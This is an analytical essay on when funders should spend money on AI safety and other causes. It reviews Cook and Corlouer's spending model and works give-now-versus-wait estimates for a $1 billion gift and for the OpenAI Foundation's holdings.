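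The model tracks three stocks: money (M), research (R) and influence (I). If the funder spends x_R a year on research and x_I on influence, then with Cook's best guesses for the inputs, the stocks change each year by

**money: r·M − x_R − x_I**

**research: x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R**

**influence: c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I**

The small exponents on spending mean that returns diminish fast. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget produces only 15% more new influence. The last terms represent depreciation. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI systems change, while influence has a half-life of less than three years because companies rise and fall and new ones enter.

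The factor c represents competition for influence. Cook set it at 1 for 2015, when Open Philanthropy began making grants in the area, and at 0.6 for 2022, and assumed it would eventually fall to 0.02. A dollar would then buy a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015. The I^0.3 term has the opposite effect, since people who already have influence find it easier to gain more.

Research and influence combine into a single number, *preparedness* (P):

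**P = (0.6·R^0.3 + 0.4·I^0.3)^(1/0.3)**

This form lets one partly substitute for the other. Cook considered the problem mainly technical, but thought that nobody could solve it in practice without some influence over developers. If AGI arrives when preparedness is P, the chance of success is

**Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))**

where P₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and l sets how steeply the chance rises. Plotted against preparedness, Q makes an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty.

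The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model averages over all dates. If p(t) is the probability of arrival at time t, the funder maximises

**∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt**

The 2% discount covers other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless. No simple formula gives the best schedule, so a computer searches for it. Cook and Corlouer warn that the search doesn't always find it.

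The model can also include a warning period, called a "fire alarm", in which the funder learns that AGI is, say, six months away and spends some share of the remaining money before it arrives. The main results leave this out. Adding a six-month warning in which the funder could spend 10% of the money raised the value of the whole plan by 36%. A one-year warning in which the funder could spend 20% raised it by 56%.

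Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also made it best to spend faster beforehand. The Center on Long-Term Risk researchers suspect the prospect works like extra starting money, which brings the steep part of the curve within reach.

### Spending by timeline and difficulty

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, its chance of going well would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of the fund, and how much better the best schedule is than spending 4% of the fund every year.

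| Median arrival | Difficulty | Best yearly spending | Gain over 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Easy | 25% | 37.6% |
| 2030 | Medium | 30% | 39.3% |
| 2030 | Hard | 35% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | Easy | 18% | 18.4% |
| 2040 | Medium | 12% | 14.9% |
| 2040 | Hard | 6–8% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | Easy | 15% | 11.8% |
| 2050 | Medium | 10% | 12.0% |
| 2050 | Hard | 5–9% | 1.55% |

Two cases are shown as ranges because Cook and Corlouer give more than one spending figure for them. The gains are percentage increases in the discounted chance of success, so a 15% gain might mean going from 20% to 23%. The gains are lower bounds, because the computer may not have found the best schedule.

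Greater difficulty raises the best rate of spending with a 2030 median but lowers it with the later medians. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. In the easy case, the funder starts close to the steep part. One more unit of preparedness adds 3.75 percentage points to the chance of success, and five or six units bring it to 50%. In the hard case, the first unit adds only 0.2 points and reaching 50% takes about 64 units, but each unit near that point adds more than six times as much as the first. Small, steady efforts therefore achieve little, and the funder needs a concentrated effort.

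If AGI is likely by 2030, the funder has to spend heavily right away. If it is likely around 2050, the funder can first let the money grow, at 20% a year initially and 8.5% eventually. Waiting also avoids losing influence to depreciation. At 25% a year, about 14% of the influence bought in 2022 would remain in 2030 and 0.1% in 2050. A funder who is too far down the curve to afford to reach the steep part should spend at a steadier rate.

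The gains from choosing the best schedule are smaller than the differences in spending might suggest. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the best schedule is barely better than the 4% rule, so moving a dollar between years would make little difference. In most cases, the best schedule is 5% to 15% better than spending exactly what the fund earns, which keeps the fund the same size. In *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, Irlam (2017) compared optimal schedules with constant spending rates across several causes and found gains of 19% to 29%, which Irlam considered only moderately important.

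Cook and Corlouer also varied the starting amount of money, which allows a rough comparison between better timing and more money. The best schedule gives a discounted chance of success of 31.7% with their standard $4 billion and 21.9% with half as much. If those results are for the medium case with a 2040 median, then following the 4% rule instead of the best schedule lowers the chance of success about as much as losing a fifth of the money.

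The best spending rate is also higher when the discount rate is higher or returns diminish more slowly, and lower when the fund grows more slowly. Even with a long timeline, a funder should spend early if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is about to become expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought this case deserved more study because the cheap influence would not be available for long.

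### How firm the numbers are

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook reports thinking about each one for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. A month after publication, Cook therefore ran a version in which nearly every input was uncertain and looked for simple plans that did well on average across the possibilities. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. The best plan that changed rate once was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

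These rates are far below the 25% to 35% in the first three rows of the table, partly because they average over long timelines as well as short ones. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field spent at most 3% a year, so the rates still support their claim that it was spending too little. But a constant 4% is the same rule that the detailed schedules easily beat. A funder who doubts the inputs has much less reason to depart from it. These results are also preliminary because Cook used few random samples.

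Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track for a funder who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of the budget has to consider how the others will respond, which makes the problem one of game theory. Cook replied that treating the field as one big funder works well enough, because everyone in it wants to avoid a catastrophe. The project had begun with work on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, an area that did have one dominant funder.

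That defence is weaker now, because Anthropic's founders and employees, the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving may disagree about when AI will arrive, even if they all want to avoid a catastrophe. In Trammell's own model, a disagreement about discount rates is enough to make one funder spend everything early while another waits.

Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable. One concerns the units of money during the warning period. Cook and Corlouer expected money to buy less research in an emergency, so they lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. But whether a lower exponent reduces the amount of research depends on the unit used for spending. In millions, $100 million is 100, and lowering the exponent cuts the amount of research from 4.0 to 1.3. In trillions, it is 0.0001, and the same change increases the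 amount of research tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.63.

Cook answered that the main results include no spending after a warning. The model also counts money in millions, so the lower exponent reduces returns as intended. A corrected version could keep one exponent and multiply the result by a fixed factor. Cook later called the original approach "subtly problematic" and had not computed the results with a corrected version. The 36% and 56% gains from a warning therefore deserve less confidence than the results in the main table.

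The model also assumes that spending never does harm and that a larger budget always buys a little more research or influence, however fast it grows. One reader suspected that spending so much faster would be a terrible idea in practice, perhaps because it would give effective altruists a reputation for waste, or because funders had already paid for every project they thought worthwhile. If either is true, the best spending rate is lower than the model's estimate, at least until the field has more good projects.

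### What a better timeline is worth

Since the best schedule depends so much on when AGI arrives, a funder might want to research timelines before spending. Cook estimated what that research could be worth in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (December 2022), which compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one from Metaculus (median 2039).

Suppose a funder who is nearly certain of the medium timeline becomes nearly certain of the short one. According to Cook's summary, switching to the matching schedule raises the chance of success by 40% if the new belief is right, while the gain for a funder who correctly switches from the short timeline to the medium one is 20%. Cook's detailed results put the first gain at 35%. Cook is also inconsistent about which mistake is worse, writing elsewhere that people who are wrongly confident in short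 timelines have the most to gain.

Donors gain almost nothing by revising their spending schedule after a small change in their beliefs, such as raising the probability of the short timeline from 40% to 60%. They can therefore ignore most monthly changes in forecasts, but should respond to one as large as the AI Futures Project's between August and November 2026.

Cook noted that even under the medium-timeline schedule, the field should have been spending much faster than it was. Because both schedules had the same next step, a funder at that point could raise spending first and study timelines afterwards.

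### What has changed since 2022

The model's starting sum of $4 billion was out of date within weeks. Cook estimated it as about 15% of the money committed to effective altruism, and more than half of that money was Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, which disappeared when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without that fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion. Cook hoped to publish an update with less money and shorter timelines. Since then, pledges of AI wealth have made the expected sum far larger.

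Timelines have also shortened since Cook and Corlouer wrote, when Metaculus's median for AGI was 2040. By early 2026 it was 2033. The 2030 median in their model was about eight years away at the time, so a donor who now expects AGI around 2033 is closest to the first three rows of the table, where the best rates are 25% to 35% a year. A donor who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts has a shorter timeline than any of the nine cases.

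The model also assumes that new money arrives in proportion to what the field already has. Cook and Corlouer knew that it actually comes in jumps as rich new donors appear, but after some early experiments they doubted that this would change their recommendations much. For a field in the position of AI safety today, it could change them a lot. Suppose a field has $1 billion now and expects another $20 billion in two years. A planner might want to spend 11% of the $21 billion total each year, or about $2.3 billion, but can't spend the new money before it arrives. The best plan is then to spend the whole $1 billion within two years, as far as organisations can use it well.

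The model's assumption that progress in AI doesn't make safety research any cheaper also looks less plausible now. Cook and Corlouer suggested that anyone who expected to use very capable AI systems as researchers could represent this by setting high returns to research during the warning period. They themselves expected very low returns then, with a doubling of money adding only 3.5% to the new research produced, because of panic, secrecy and a shortage of people with access to the right systems. MacAskill expects nearly the opposite, and might have a large donor give only 5% of their budget before 2030. If he and Davidson are right about AI labour, saving much more might well be optimal in a corrected version of the model.

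More recent work could also improve the model's inputs. For example, a new version could use Forethought's estimates of leverage to weight p(t).

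## A full estimate for one billion dollars moved forward four years

A donor deciding whether to give $1 billion in 2026 or in 2030 can compare the two options with six inputs and a calculator. Planning a whole spending schedule would require a computer model with dozens of inputs. Every number in this table is an assumption, and some are little better than guesses.

| Input | Assumed value | Meaning |
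|---|---|---|
| Investment return | 10% a year | $1 billion grows to $1.46 billion |
| Survival probability, S | 0.67 | Seven-year median, same chance every year |
| Post-arrival value factor, w | 0 | Money is useless once transformative AI arrives |
| Diminishing returns, η | 0.5 | Doubling a year's spending cuts the value of an extra dollar by 29% |
| Other donors' spending | $1 billion in 2026, $5 billion in 2030 | New AI wealth reaches the field |
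| Learning | 10% | Better choices make each 2030 dollar do 10% more good |

The field could be AI safety in a broad sense. The estimate also assumes that the work would be just as useful in 2030 if AI had not arrived by then. A grant with an earlier deadline would need a lower k.

### The base case

For a gift of $10,000, the formula is enough. Crowding reduces the value of a later dollar to 5^(−0.5), or 0.447, and learning raises that to 0.492, which is k. Waiting is then worth

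1.464 × 0.67 × 0.492 = **0.48**

so each dollar given now gains 52 cents over the same dollar given in 2030.

The billion is as large as everything other donors spend in 2026, so it needs the whole curve. One unit here is the good that $1 billion would do if every dollar did as much as the next dollar given today. Giving now raises the field's spending from $1 billion to $2 billion, which does

2 × (√2 − √1) = **0.83**

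Giving later raises it from $5 billion to $6.46 billion. After allowing for AI and learning, that does

2 × (√6.46 − √5) × 0.67 × 1.1 = **0.45**

Moving the billion forward therefore gains 0.38 units, or $380 million worth of good at today's marginal value. Moving the first dollar gains 58 cents, and moving the last gains 22 cents. Since even the last dollar gains something, this donor should move the whole sum.

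Other donors' spending, rather than AI timelines, determines whether it is better to give now or wait in this case. Even if AI were certain not to arrive by 2030, waiting with a small gift would be worth only 0.72 times as much as giving now. If other donors' spending stayed at $1 billion, waiting would be worth 1.08 times as much, despite the one-in-three chance that AI arrives first.

### Changing one input at a time

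Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the other five.

| Change | Small gift: value of waiting | Whole billion: now | Whole billion: later | Gain from giving the billion now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Median timeline 3 years (S = 0.40) | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Median timeline 15 years (S = 0.83) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
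| w = 3 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 1.12 | −0.29 |
| η = 0 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | −0.08 |
| η = 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Others still spend $1 billion | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Others spend $10 billion | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5% return | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 20% return | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 35% return | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.96 | −0.13 |
| No learning | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
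| Learning doubles the good per dollar | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

The median timeline can't reverse the answer, however long it is. Any of the other five inputs can, though some would have to change a great deal. Waiting becomes better at these points:

| Input | Small gift | Whole billion |
|---|---|---|
| Investment return | above 32% a year | above 30% a year |
| w | above 2.2 | above 1.7 |
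| Rise in others' spending over four years | below 16% | below 4% |
| Gain from learning | above 128% | above 102% |
| η | below 0.05 | below 0.06 |

The return and w are the inputs most open to dispute. A 30% return is well within what some donors expect from AI shares, and MacAskill and Davidson's case for waiting implies a w well above 1. It is much harder to believe that η is 0.05, that four years of learning would double the value of a grant, or that AI safety will receive hardly any of the new AI wealth.

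The thresholds for the return, w and learning are lower for the billion than for the small gift, because spending $1 billion at once in a $1 billion field uses up more of the best opportunities than adding $1.46 billion to a $5 billion field.

### A project that takes three years

The base case assumes that a grant has its effect as soon as the donor gives it. If the grant pays for a research programme that takes three years to produce anything, the estimate should use S(7)/S(3) in place of S. This ratio is the share of its value that the programme keeps if it is delayed by four years.

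If the yearly chance is constant, this ratio equals S and nothing changes. With the log-normal timeline, the ratio is 0.56, compared with 0.79 for immediate work, so the value of waiting to give a small gift falls from 0.57 to 0.40, and the gain from giving the billion four years earlier rises from 0.30 to 0.45.

Multiplying 0.79 by 0.56 would be a mistake, because the ratio already includes the chance that AI arrives before the donor gives. That would put the value of waiting at 0.32. The estimates for both dates now use a different unit, though, which is the good a dollar does in a slow programme started today, after allowing for the chance that the programme finishes too late.

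### High returns, with and without richer rivals

Inputs usually change together. Suppose AI shares return 50% a year, which turns $1 billion into $5.06 billion in four years, and w is 1, which means the date of AI's arrival makes no difference. If others still spend $5 billion in 2030, a small gift is worth 2.49 times as much later as it is now. The whole billion achieves 2.06 units if given later, compared with 0.83 if given now.

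That leaves out the growth in other donors' AI shares. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to dedicate about 20% of its shares to the "public good". A boom would raise the value of those shares along with the donor's own. If the $5 billion forecast assumed that other donors' wealth would grow by 10% a year, growth of 50% a year would raise their 2030 spending to $17.3 billion.

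| Others spend in 2030 | η | Small gift: value of waiting | Whole billion: now | Whole billion: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.5 | 2.49 | 0.83 | 2.06 |
| $17.3 billion | 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| $5 billion | 1 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| $17.3 billion | 1 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

With η at 0.5, Manifund's point about other donors' shares removes much of the advantage of waiting, but not all of it. With η at 1, growth in other donors' wealth cancels growth in the donor's own, and giving now is much better. Giving now becomes better than waiting when η is above about 0.6 for a small gift, or about 0.66 for the billion. The η for AI safety could be above or below those figures.

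*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay for people who own shares in AI companies, argues that high returns may also come with early arrival. If a 50% return is paired with a three-year median and a w of 0, and other donors spend only $5 billion, waiting is worth 1.00 for a small gift and 0.82 units for the billion. The choice is then close to a tie, even before accounting for any growth in other donors' wealth.

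A donor unsure which future to expect can weight the gains by probability. If η is 0.5 and the alternative is the base case, waiting with the billion is better when the donor puts the chance of the first scenario, where only the donor's own wealth booms, above 23%. For the second scenario, where other donors get richer too, the threshold is 47%.

### How other estimates compare

Most published estimates cover only part of this calculation.

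| Estimate | Wait | Growth of savings | Chance AI arrives first | What changes the good each dollar does | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case above | 4 years | 10% a year | 33% | Other donors, learning | 0.48 |
| Kaufman's example | 1 year | None | None | Others' giving rises tenfold, η = 1 | 0.11 |
| Comment on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity* | 1 year | Left open | Not separate | All reasons for urgency, less a gain from learning | 0.71 before growth |
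| Manifund's example | Until savings grow tenfold | Tenfold | None | Donor's share of giving falls from half to 1% | 0.02 |
| Founders Pledge's donor, Mary | 10 years | Index fund | None | One factor for all changes in cost-effectiveness | 9 |

The results range from 0.02 to 9, but the authors disagree less than that range suggests. Kaufman and Manifund were illustrating the effect of other donors' money, so they chose numbers that made it large. Founders Pledge wrote in 2020, before most of the AI wealth existed. The commenter labelled the inputs "fake numbers".

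The essay on selling shares gives no overall figure, but claims that its advice holds even if the shares grow substantially faster than the market, up to 32% a year in the base case. One reader replied that a mix of Google, Nvidia and TSMC shares, half of it bought with borrowed money, had returned about 64% a year. If that continued for four years, waiting to give a small gift would be worth 2.4 times as much as giving it now. However, the reader admitted some cherry-picking, and borrowing would also multiply any losses.

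Readers of the essay also disagreed about how soon new money would come. One doubted that it would arrive in a year or two, arguing that existing funders could already have spent ten times as much, so something other than a lack of money must be holding them back. If so, the $5 billion that others are assumed to spend in 2030 is too high, which favours waiting.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds the largest sum that somebody might move forward. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its stake at $167 billion at the end of 2025 ($140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares). At the November valuation reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), the stake would be worth about $325 billion, or less if sales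 of new shares have diluted it.

The Foundation has given away very little of this so far. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and preparing society for AI, without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, some of which would count towards the $25 billion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by 4 December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

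A billion dollars is 0.6% of the stake's value at the end of 2025. If the Foundation spent $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years. Assuming a constant yearly chance of transformative AI and a median arrival time of seven years, the Foundation could expect to spend only 37% of the money before transformative AI arrived. Spending the $25 billion evenly over five years would raise that to 79%. The Foundation says it is ramping up, so the 37% figure illustrates the risk of staying at $1 billion a year and is not a forecast.

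#### Manheim's argument

David Manheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, argues that the Foundation should spend tens of billions a year, and that faster spending is right in each of three possible futures. OpenAI may keep growing quickly without transforming the world, in which case the Foundation will get richer faster than it gives. OpenAI may build superintelligence, after which charity matters much less. Or OpenAI's share price may collapse, in which case the Foundation should have sold at today's price.

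The second and third futures favour giving early, since w is low in one and G is below 1 in the other, but the first doesn't by itself. Michael Townsend, replying to Manheim, asked whether grantees would rather have $100 today or $10,000 in six years, and thought many would choose to wait. Manheim answered that a fund growing that fast could give $20 billion a year and lose only about 13% of its eventual value. The loss is 11% if each year's gift is made at the end of the year and 25% if it is made at the start, so his figure is roughly right. But a small share of an enormous fund may be worth more than the early gifts. Manheim also replied, more convincingly, that if $20 billion is hard to spend well now, $15 trillion will be far harder.

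The estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly returns fall, and Manheim's own figures imply that they fall slowly. Manheim suggests that charities recommended by GiveWell could use perhaps $1 billion at around $5,000 per life saved, and ten times as much at $6,000, which implies an η of only 0.08. In the LessWrong discussion of *$1 billion is not enough*, Manheim adds that accepting $10,000 per life might make room for nearly $50 billion a year, which implies an η of about 0.18. With returns this flat, the Foundation can do a lot of good with a huge gift now, but nearly as much by giving later.

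The next table shows estimates for moving $10 billion forward four years. The other inputs are the same as in the base case unless a row lists a change. Amounts are in billions of dollars' worth of good at today's marginal value.

| Assumption | Given now | Given later | Gain from giving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.18 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| η = 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| η = 0.18, median timeline 3 years (S = 0.40) | 7.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

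With η at 0.18 and a seven-year median, the gain is only about 5 cents per dollar, and it disappears if OpenAI's shares return more than 12% a year. With a three-year median, the shares would have to return about 30% a year to erase the gain. Manheim's case therefore depends heavily on short timelines, partly by design, because it appeals to what OpenAI's leaders say they believe. Tobias Häberli questioned whether the rest of the OpenAI Foundation's board shares Sam Altman's view of when AGI will come. In September, after Häberli raised this, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who has written about when to give, had joined the board.

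#### Would selling the shares lower their price?

To give $20 billion a year, the Foundation would have to sell OpenAI shares on a larger scale than existing owners have so far. Employees and former employees sold about $7 billion worth in 2026, after sales of $6.6 billion the previous October and $1.5 billion in 2024, according to Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*. OpenAI itself is having trouble finding buyers, and the Foundation would be competing with it for the same investors. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that in September the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and that on 1 December it was still trying to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

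Manheim replies that if a sale by the Foundation could make the price collapse, the shares were a bubble anyway. But even without a bubble, a large seller often has to accept a lower price because few buyers have billions of dollars ready, and buyers may also wonder what a controlling shareholder knows. Manheim's argument about control is stronger, since the agreement with state attorneys general lets the Foundation appoint the company's directors no matter how many ordinary shares it sells.

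In the base case, the donor could lose half the billion by selling early at a low price and still do as much good as by waiting. For the $10 billion, with flat returns and a seven-year median, an 8% discount would erase the gain from giving earlier. Both figures assume that the Foundation could sell at full price in 2030. If a large sale would lower the price just as much then, the discount mostly cancels out of the comparison.

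OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, so a possible compromise is to wait six months for a public market. With a seven-year median timeline, waiting loses about 5% to AI risk but could easily save more than that on the price.

The Foundation might also bring spending forward without selling many shares early. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* proposes that it guarantee advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. Companies and investors would put up the early money, and the Foundation would pay later, when its shares were easier to sell. This works best for identifiable products, such as a drug, and less well for work like building trust with legislators.

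#### Could it give that much well?

Häberli accepted that the Foundation should speed up, but pointed out that Coefficient Giving directed only a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and that 2025 was the first year it directed more than $1 billion. Häberli suggested a public target of giving 5% of assets a year by 2028. That would be $8.4 billion a year at the stake's value at the end of 2025, or about $16 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation.

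A critic in the LessWrong discussion went further and thought it nearly impossible to give away $10 billion productively. The critic argued that good data on cost-effectiveness is sparse, few people know how to interpret it, a new foundation can't easily tell which experts to hire, and billions of dollars attract fraud. The critic worried most about AI safety, where a lot of new money might mainly produce mediocre research.

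Manheim agreed about AI safety but not about global health, where evaluators and large charities already exist. Fully funding GiveWell and GiveDirectly would use $2–3 billion, and the Foundation could hire grantmakers with verifiable track records. It has already recruited Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. Manheim would also tolerate some waste, arguing that keeping fraud below 10% is far easier than keeping it to 0.1%.

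Both sides can be right about different amounts. The first $3 billion looks fairly safe, but nobody in the discussion gave any detail on where the next $20 billion should go. In June the Foundation was still finalising $130 million of grants for AI resilience and had not yet found an executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). In the base case, giving $1 billion now is still better even if rushed grants do 30% less good than patient ones, and the loss would have to reach 45% to change the answer. For the $10 billion with flat returns and a seven-year median, a 7% loss is enough to change it.

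### What a campaign to speed up giving is worth

Someone with much less money might try to persuade the Foundation, or any other large donor, to move faster. The value of the attempt is

**probability of success × dollars moved × gain per dollar**

Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a donor gives $1 billion in 2026 instead of 2030 by two percentage points. In the base case, the campaign is worth 0.02 × $1 billion × 0.38, or $7.6 million. That would justify a budget of $1 million but not $10 million. Counting the full $1 billion, instead of only the gain from giving it earlier, would put the campaign's value at $20 million.

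The estimate must use only the amount by which the campaign raises the probability of a further acceleration. The OpenAI Foundation approved about 25 times as much in eight months of 2026 as it granted in all of 2025, and it had planned much of that giving before Manheim's essay appeared. If the campaign raises the chance of a further acceleration from 28% to 30%, the right figure is 2 percentage points, even if the acceleration happens.

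Campaigners also tend to overestimate how much earlier they get a donor to give. Persuading a donor to give one year earlier is worth less than a third as much as persuading them to give four years earlier. If the base-case inputs change steadily over the four years, giving the $1 billion one year earlier does an extra $110 million worth of good, and the same campaign is worth $2.2 million.

The gain per dollar can be negative. If AI shares return 50% a year, w is 1 and other donors spend only $5 billion, moving the billion forward does $1.23 billion worth of harm. A campaign with a 2% chance of success would then do $25 million of expected harm. A campaigner who gives this scenario more than a 23% chance, and the base case the rest, should either not campaign or ask the donor to prepare to give later.

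Finally, the $7.6 million is measured in dollars of the donor's own kind of giving. The OpenAI Foundation's programmes include Alzheimer's research, public health data and help for community groups. If a campaigner thinks a dollar spent on these does a fifth as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, the $7.6 million is worth only about $1.5 million of AI safety spending to them. Persuading the Foundation to move the same billion into AI safety, without changing the date, could be worth considerably more.
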